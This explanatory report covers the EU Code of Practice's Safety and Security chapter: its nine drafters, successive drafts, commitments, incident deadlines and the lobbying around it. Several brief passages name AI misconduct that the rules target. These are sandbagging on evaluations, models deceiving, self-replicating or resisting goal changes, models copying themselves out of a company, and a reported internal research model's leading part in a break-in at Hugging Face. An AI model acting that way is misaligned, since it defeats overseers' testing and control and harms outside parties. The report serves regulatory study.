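# Who drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

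## Who wrote the chapter, and how did three working groups produce one text?

Nine independent experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired one of three working groups. The six vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl in Samwald's group, Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar in Bengio's, and Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel in Schaake's. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, lists all nine on its title page. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

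The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider, meaning any company or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for the few providers whose models fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category.

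### The law behind the chapter

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since 1 August 2024. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with large effects on the EU market that can spread at scale. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a first filter. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers). The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) explained to prospective participants that this threshold is not final in either direction. A provider above it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below it, based on factors such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and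 the tools it can access. The threshold was still in place when the European Commission updated its questions and answers on the Code in July 2026.

Article 55 gives providers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article is short and its wording is general. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity and incident reports "without undue delay", and a company's lawyers could interpret either phrase strictly or loosely.

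Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply the detail. The EU usually does this through a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. No such standard existed for these models, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. A code was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

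Following the Code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but not the "presumption of conformity" that commentators often attribute to it. Under Article 55(2), reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard appears, and the Commission still judges whether they comply. The next sentence of the Article reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, as far as they cover the duties in question. A company with that presumption is treated as compliant unless the regulator shows otherwise. The drafters wrote in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

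Signing the Code still has a practical advantage. The European Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must prove by other adequate means that it meets them.

### How the AI Office chose the nine

The AI Office's call for participants ran from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Companies, civil society groups and academics could apply to join the plenary, the assembly that would comment on drafts. Academics and other independent experts could also volunteer to lead a working group. An opinion article in Euronews (2024) traced the idea of independent leadership to the EU's earlier code on disinformation, where, after a weak first version, the Commission had pressed the participants to accept an academic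 as chair.

The European AI Office set three criteria for chairs and vice-chairs. Candidates needed expertise in the subject of at least one group, evidence that they could run the process, such as experience of moderating large discussions or condensing many submissions, and independence from financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality. Each applicant had to declare direct and indirect interests and send a CV. The AI Office said that it might publish the declarations of those it appointed. Chairs and vice-chairs received no pay, although the call listed weekly commitments and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025. They also signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

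The European Commission (2024) added geographical diversity and gender balance to the list of criteria when it announced the appointments on 30 September. The posts and expertise below are those it gave at the time.

| Expert | Working group | Post at appointment | Relevant expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | 2, risk assessment (chair) | Associate professor, Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Medical University of Vienna | AI in science and medicine; making such systems safe and reliable |
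| Marta Ziosi | 2 (vice-chair) | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for frontier AI; algorithmic bias |
| Alexander Zacherl | 2 (vice-chair) | Independent systems designer | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical research and autonomous-systems evaluation teams; earlier at DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio | 3, technical mitigation (chair) | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute | Pioneer of deep learning; 2018 Turing Award |
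| Daniel Privitera | 3 (vice-chair) | Founder and executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | 3 (vice-chair) | PhD candidate in AI, University of Cambridge | Former adviser to the UK technology secretary; co-founded the AI Safety Institute |
| Marietje Schaake | 4, internal governance (chair) | Fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centred AI | Member of the European Parliament 2009–2019; UN advisory body on AI |
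| Markus Anderljung | 4 (vice-chair) | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | AI regulation and compute governance; former deputy director of the research group GovAI |
| Anka Reuel | 4 (vice-chair) | PhD candidate in computer science, Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

The nine are AI researchers and policy specialists. Three are women, and several are early in their careers. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Anderljung had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. Only Zacherl's official biography includes a job at a leading AI developer. The Commission listed seven of the nine under an EU country, but only Samwald and Privitera held a post at an institution in the EU.

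The list includes few, if any, practising lawyers or specialists in technical standard-setting, though Ziosi has researched standards. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2025) objected to this during the drafting. Two of the Code's 13 experts were law professors, but both sat in group 1, on transparency and copyright. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired that group, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs. These four were the remaining experts, and their work became the Code's other two chapters.

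### Four versions in eight months

The AI Office divided the safety work among three groups. Group 2 was to decide which risks count and how to assess them, group 3 was to cover technical safeguards, including cybersecurity, and group 4 was to cover companies' internal procedures, including incident reporting. This was a sensible way to divide work among nine unpaid people but a less natural way to write rules, since a company cannot choose safeguards before it has assessed the risk, and can do neither reliably unless somebody inside is responsible for it. Over successive drafts, the chairs mostly worked on fitting the three parts together.

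| Version | For all providers | For models with systemic risk | Form of the safety part | Performance indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | 5 measures | 17 measures | Separate risk taxonomy, then a shared measure and three blocks matching the groups | Planned |
| 19 December 2024 | 2 commitments | 19 commitments | One section, with four shared commitments ahead of the three blocks | Preliminary examples |
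| 11 March 2025 | 2 commitments | 16 commitments | A single "Safety and Security Section" in its own document | Dropped |
| 10 July 2025 | 2 commitments | 10 commitments | A separate chapter | None |

The totals in the first row are not quite comparable with the rest. The top level in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was the "measure", with sub-measures beneath it. From December, the top level was the "commitment", with measures below it.

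The chairs had started work only in October when they published that first draft, which they described as light in detail. They included open questions throughout to guide the comments. The safety part began with a taxonomy of risks and a measure on the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a provider sets out how it assesses, limits and accepts systemic risk across its models. The three groups' measures followed in separate blocks, with four on risk assessment, three on technical mitigation and eight on governance.

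Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared five weeks later. It kept the blocks but moved two subjects out of them. The first was the report, later called the Model Report, in which a provider applies its Framework to one model and justifies releasing it. In November, this had been under technical mitigation. The second was the timing of risk assessment over a model's life, which had been under risk assessment. Both joined the taxonomy and the Framework in a common opening part because neither belonged to one group. The chairs admitted that they had spent the time on individual provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together".

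In March 2025, the chairs gave the work of groups 2, 3 and 4 a common name, the "Safety & Security Section", in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had called it "Section III" in December, and the opening statements and tables of contents of the two earlier drafts used "Safety and Security" only for the Framework and the reports. The structure also changed. The Commission released the third draft as four files, one containing the detailed safety measures. The commitment on identifying risks now came directly after the one on the model's lifecycle, with no group heading between them, and the taxonomy became an appendix.

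In March the chairs also removed the key performance indicators. These were meant to be the lowest and most concrete level of the Code, and the AI Office would have used them to tell whether a company had carried out a measure. In both earlier drafts, the chairs had sketched a scheme in which a provider whose model turned out to have capability X would put mitigations Y in place, tracked by indicators Z. In December they offered examples, some quantitative and some qualitative, and asked for comments. When they removed the indicators, they wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments" and told readers not to expect any indicators in the final text. They gave no fuller reason in their drafting plan, though their stated aims for the round were to streamline and simplify. The AI Office had asked for indicators only "as appropriate", so the chairs were not obliged to keep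 any.

A numerical test written in 2025 would soon have been outdated because the models change so fast. But without one, much depends on what a provider chooses to report and on how well the AI Office can judge it.

The final version appeared almost ten weeks after the legal deadline, with ten safety commitments instead of sixteen. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, so the lower number is a poor guide to how much the text demands. Risk assessment along the lifecycle was a separate commitment in March and is now part of the measure on implementing the Framework. Assessing whether a company's Framework is adequate, and whether the company follows it, was a separate governance commitment in December and is now part of the measure on updating the Framework. The first measure draws on all three groups, since a provider's Framework has to contain its criteria for acceptable risk,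 the mitigations it would need at each level of risk, and the allocation of responsibility inside the company.

The three groups stayed separate even though their texts were merged. The July 2025 title page still lists the nine as chairs and vice-chairs of groups 2, 3 and 4. The AI Office had planned to designate one chair to consolidate drafts across all the groups but never did, so the chairs combined the texts themselves with the AI Office's help.

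### What the experts decided and what others supplied

The nine drafted the text with input from many other people. Nearly 1,000 attended the online kick-off on 30 September 2024, and the European Commission later put the total at more than 1,400 participants, including Member States' representatives. For the whole Code, it counted over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

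These participants could comment in writing and in working group meetings, but they had no vote. The European AI Office asked them to seek common ground and asked the chairs to reflect the submissions "as far as possible", so the chairs had to choose when submissions conflicted. The chairs said the feedback led to "substantial changes" in successive drafts, but this is their own assessment and doesn't show whose comments changed which clauses.

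As the Code's main addressees, providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops in each round, a channel that most others lacked. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the AI Office committed to sharing the minutes with the plenary. In March 2025, after two of the three drafts had gone through consultation, the chairs announced plans for extra workshops with civil society organisations and with companies that build products on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

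The AI Office's official role was to facilitate. In practice it chose the chairs, set the boundaries of the groups, organised the consultations and gave legal advice. It also gave group 2 a proposal from which to develop the taxonomy of risks, so the experts had a starting point for deciding what the chapter should cover. The AI Office kept control over which models and companies the duties cover, which it addressed in separate guidelines. This mattered to the drafters because they had assumed that only a small number of models and providers would ever qualify. In December 2024 they warned that the text might need significant changes if that assumption proved wrong. By March they thought that information from the AI Office had confirmed it.

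The AI Board, which represents the Member States, had less influence on the wording. Its members and members of the European Parliament met the chairs between drafts. The Board's formal power came at the end, when it had to assess the finished code.

The experts considered this advice and decided what to put in the final text. The Commission was careful to present it that way, announcing in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had "received" the Code from 13 independent experts. It is therefore fair to say that the nine wrote the chapter, with two qualifications. First, the title page lists people by group, not by passage, and the confidentiality declarations make it hard to establish who argued for what. Second, the drafters knew that their text needed official approval to be of any use to companies, and that the Commission could write common rules itself if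 the Code failed.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board found the Code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025). The finding covered all twelve commitments, ten on safety and two on transparency and copyright, and made the Code usable under Article 55(2). Under the Act, the Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the Union, but only through a separate implementing act.

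## What must a company that signs the chapter do?

A signatory promises to set its own standard in advance for how much risk it will accept from its models, to assess each model against that standard, and to hold back any model that fails. The chapter's ten commitments set out how it must do this. Commitment 1 covers the Framework, 2 to 4 risk assessment, 5 and 6 safeguards, 7 the Model Report, 8 responsibilities inside the company, 9 serious incidents, and 10 record-keeping and publication. Much of the detail is in four appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online with the rest of the text.

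### The Framework

The Framework has to take into account every model with systemic risk that the company is developing, selling or using.

Its core is a set of systemic risk tiers, measurable levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. A provider worried about biological weapons might put a model in tier 1 if it only repeats textbook material, tier 2 if it can help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and tier 3 if it can guide a novice through the whole process. The provider must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For each tier, the provider outlines the safeguards a model at that level would need.

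The provider must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions. For example, a company that expects to reach tier 3 in nine months knows it has about that long to build the tier 3 safeguards.

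The Framework also names who is responsible for managing risk at each level of the company. It describes when the company will run quick tests during a model's development, whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and how the company will update the document.

### From identifying a risk to holding back a model

A provider must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before it places a model on the EU market. Lighter checks, such as automated tests, continue throughout the model's life and can trigger another full assessment.

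The provider begins by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeps those that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever that exercise turns up, it must always assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes attacks or accidents significantly easier to cause or more damaging.
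- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

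Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks when the chapter came out. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the list as too narrow, describing it as a compromise that mostly reflects traditional AI safety concerns and barely mentions fundamental rights. Providers can still consider discrimination and privacy in the open-ended exercise, but they judge for themselves whether those risks are systemic.

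For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity, either as a number or in a word such as "moderate". The provider draws on evidence such as research literature and incident records, and on tests of the model. Testers must be as skilled at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it is being tested.

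The provider then compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because the model's abilities may improve after the test, the test may have missed something, and safeguards may fail. In the biological example, a model that scored just below tier 3 might need tier 3 safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter does not set its size.

If the risks are acceptable, the company can proceed. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. None of these is compulsory, but the chosen safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026)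 found these measures limited for agents, AI systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. The Code lists loss of control as a risk, but they found that it does not discuss emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents.

### Outside evaluators and security

Independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model. The evaluators cannot depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company may go without independent evaluators in two cases. The first is if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The second is if the model is "similarly safe or safer", meaning it is no more capable or risky than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the chapter's publication. Companies mostly release new flagship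 models because they are more capable, so the second exemption should matter mainly for smaller models.

Outside scrutiny continues after release, when the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally must not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

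A company must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to guard against, including at least insiders and non-state groups. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. "Insiders" includes AI models that try to copy themselves out. The chapter does not name state attackers, but a company must include any other attackers it expects. An appendix lists security measures, such as encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keeping a register of every copy. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

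### The Model Report and who answers for it

In the Model Report, the provider explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and what would make that explanation fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the provider's interpretation. It also includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. Finally, the provider describes the model's safeguards and their limits, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

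The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Companies publish only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this condition for limiting public scrutiny.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research, own the risks. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors their work. An audit function assures the board that the system is adequate. Companies can organise themselves differently, but one that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the measure on responsibilities. Signatories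 must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter lists protection for staff who report risks to the authorities as one sign of such a culture.

Because this commitment was hard to interpret, the European Commission published a report on it in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report analyses the commitment's wording, purpose and legal context, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. Most of the report covers the four roles, which most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist for them.

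### Incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its self-copying | 5 days |
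| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All these deadlines depend on actual harm or a breach. A near miss alone does not trigger them, although the company must consider near misses when it reassesses risk. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act itself may leave some future AI incidents unreportable.

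### A worked example

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 1 June 2027 that its new model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and releases the model on 8 July. Ignoring public holidays, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What is due | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2027 | Confirmed Framework | Two weeks before release, which is earlier than four weeks after notification (29 June) |
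| 1 July 2027 | Unredacted Framework at the AI Office | Five business days after confirmation on 24 June |
| 8 July 2027 | Model Report | Day of release |
| 29 July 2027 | Model Report, if the provider may delay it | 15 business days after release |
| 8 January 2028 | Updated Model Report | Six months after the first, if delivered on 8 July |
| 8 July 2028 | Framework assessment | 12 months after release |

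A Framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require. If the company confirms it before 24 June, the AI Office must also receive it earlier.

The provider can use the July extension only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The provider must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risk landscape. With the extension, the AI Office could wait three weeks after release for the full test results. Even without it, the provider can submit the Model Report on release day, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to approve the model before release.

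The six-month update applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the company will put a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. But the company must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If a planned change to the model would do this, the company must finish the update before releasing the change.

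The yearly Framework assessment has no comparable exemption. The company must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether staff are following it, and plan remedies for any failures. It must do this early if it has reason to believe that either condition is not met, for example after a serious incident.

### How much do companies decide for themselves?

The chapter sets no maximum level of risk. Two companies could draw their tiers differently, release equally dangerous models and both claim to have followed the Code. Papadatos contrasted this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that companies get too little guidance on turning tiers and thresholds into a working system.

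Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make less visible decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. This is only partly right for signatories. Commitment 10 requires them to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see them.

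The case for flexibility is that nobody yet knows where most of the limits should be. Papadatos wanted explicit thresholds eventually, but accepted that they were hard to define for every risk while AI risk management was so immature. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that flexibility may help the rules adapt, but they expect companies to interpret the rules differently and enforcement to become harder.

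Companies' discretion has limits. They must set tiers for the four specified risks and justify them to the AI Office. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company's opinion does not decide what is appropriate. But the AI Office would have to show that the company's reasoning was inadequate.

Setting the criteria in advance is meant to compensate for some of this. A provider can still revise its Framework, so CSET went too far when it argued that predefined criteria stop a provider from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release. The protection depends on whether anyone notices the revision.

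### When companies change their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often companies' own accounts of such revisions leave changes out. Zhu collected public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements, then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as "material" if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

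Usually they would not. In the eight pairs where the company had published an account, 64% of the 392 material changes failed this test. The accounts gave no hint of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the general type of change, but not its substance or direction. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It changed the comparison to "historical rates" and removed the example figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

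Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes in their accounts, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

A Claude model did much of the initial coding, other checks also relied on Claude models, and no second person coded the changes independently. The 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% figure because the models disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, which affects only the 64% figure. Both figures leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit.

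The chapter requires each Framework update to have a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the Framework has changed. Zhu argues that a company could meet the changelog requirement with the kind of general description that hid many changes in the study, and proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. The chapter does not explicitly require such a list, but the AI Office could arguably demand one already, since the chapter says its terms should be read in light of their purpose.

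The study used public documents, and some of the revisions predate the Code, so it does not test compliance with the changelog duty. The AI Office receives each unredacted version within five business days and can compare versions itself, while outsiders may see only summaries.

### Models that never leave the company

Commentators disagree about whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2025, Papadatos argued in AI Frontiers that they do not, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. On his reading, a model used exclusively for a company's own AI research falls outside the Code. He called this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

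Andrš took the opposite position in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare in September 2026, arguing that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. The question had become urgent after an internal OpenAI research model played a leading part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

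The Act does not exempt all internal use. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says purely internal models are generally out of scope, but only if they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. Freshfields, another law firm, lists use in internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. A research model that helps build a company's commercial models is harder to classify, because it could be essential to those products or could fall under the Act's exception for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four legal routes to covering internal models and treats the research exception as a particularly complex objection.

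The chapter's wording favours broader coverage. Signatories must consider models they are "using" when they write the Framework, and the glossary's definition of use includes a company's own use. Signatories can continue a model's "development" or "use" only if its risks are acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the model has helped develop or evaluate other models. If a model is on the market, its internal versions with fewer safeguards count towards its risk.

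The chapter is weaker for a separate model that the company never releases. The deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report depend on placing a model on the market, so an unreleased model may never trigger them. A voluntary code also cannot extend the Act to models the law leaves out. Papadatos's reading was therefore too categorical, but under Andrš's "may", a company with a research-only model could still argue that it owes the AI Office no report.

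## How did the chairs defend the chapter, and against what criticism?

In a joint statement on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the Code, the nine drafters called the Safety and Security chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Most of the statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, lists what the Commission still had to do for the rules to succeed.

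Calling the chapter the best of its kind was a more modest claim than it sounds, because it had few rivals. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) described the Code as the first major effort anywhere to turn general AI safety principles into enforceable measures. The hope of global standards was more ambitious. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) partly supports this hope. It argues that the EU's rules offer vital lessons for other governments, but also notes that many countries are moving away from hard regulation of AI.

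The nine did not say which trade-offs they meant, and their confidentiality declarations limit what they can disclose. But Bengio had already described one in public on 8 February 2025. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio (2025) told a security audience that the draft called for developers to meet Security Level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal groups and insiders, while level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states. Bengio acknowledged "some pushback" against the requirement, and he also expected security specialists to ask why he had not demanded level 4 or 5. He answered that those levels needed new research, which governments should fund heavily, and that it was perhaps too early to enforce them. He called level 3 "a good compromise" for now.

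In the same talk, Bengio said that security measures should be designed for the AI of the next one to three years, not for existing models. Level 3 fits that advice poorly if more capable models attract more capable attackers. The final chapter partly addresses this by requiring companies to also plan for any stronger attackers they expect. Bengio also regretted that data centre security was outside the Code's scope.

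### Pressure to delay or weaken the rules

Bengio expected the political pressure to grow. In mid-February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* that Bengio was preparing for attempts "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act". Bengio rejected some of the criticism of the draft and said the Code should create a level playing field and encourage innovation in AI safety. Without common rules, a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that does not.

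The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that spring, opposing the Code in its current form. It called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act until it had dealt with US concerns, according to *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The letter was not public, so this account relies on an unnamed source, though a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received it. The reported objections were to the Code and the Act as a whole, not specifically to the safety chapter.

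The Commission responded that it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, Kroet (2025) reports an AI Office official saying that American companies were still taking part and that their attitude did not seem to have changed with the new administration.

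On 3 July, a week before publication, 46 chief executives of European companies separately wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for a two-year pause and simpler rules. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and "high-risk" AI systems, another category in the Act that includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring. As quoted in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, they argued that the rules threatened "the ability of all industries to deploy AI" at a competitive scale.

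The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. The chapter would affect companies like these mainly through the models they buy. Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, had a more direct interest. The nine did not mention the letter in their statement, but they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

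Caroli and Uuk (2025) gave a fuller reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Caroli had been an adviser in the European Parliament, and Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting, so neither was a neutral observer. They pointed out that the duties came from the Act, not the Code, so pausing the Code alone would have left companies with the same duties and less guidance. They also answered 33 startup founders and investors who had complained on 30 June that the Code was incomplete. Participants had seen an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July.

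Caroli and Uuk added that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had acknowledged at the Paris AI summit in February that the Code largely matched industry best practice. The Forum's statement is useful evidence against the claim that the rules were unworkable, although it referred to an earlier draft.

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission declined at the time to offer a general grace period. The executives later got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems. A 2026 regulation delayed the deadline for most of these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The regulation did not change the 2 August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, so providers covered by the chapter gained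 no extra time.

### Did companies have too much influence?

Other critics thought the drafters and the Commission had already given companies too much. In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Two months later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Both complaints were about the Code as a whole.

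Caroli and Uuk, who defended the Code against the executives, agreed with part of this criticism. They wrote that the experts and the AI Office had spent the final two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible", and that the text was substantially weaker than earlier versions. They thought it understandable to reserve workshops for model providers, who would have to carry out the measures, but noted that civil society had no equivalent.

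The chairs had written in March 2025 that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). In July, the nine said the chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. The chairs did not answer the complaint about unequal access in either statement. But access does not prove influence over a particular clause, and some changes may simply have made the text more workable.

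Schaake has made a similar complaint about technology policy in general. In May 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026) discussed her thesis that a handful of technology companies have effectively staged a "coup" over democratic functions. She had talked about the Code itself on The AI Policy Podcast on 5 September 2025. *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025) covered the drafting, how the Code helps companies demonstrate compliance, and the systemic risks the Act addresses.

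On 25 June 2025, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations urged von der Leyen to resist industry pressure. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's article *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They also argued that weaker rules would shift the burden of compliance to startups and other small firms. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot easily test that model for dangerous abilities.

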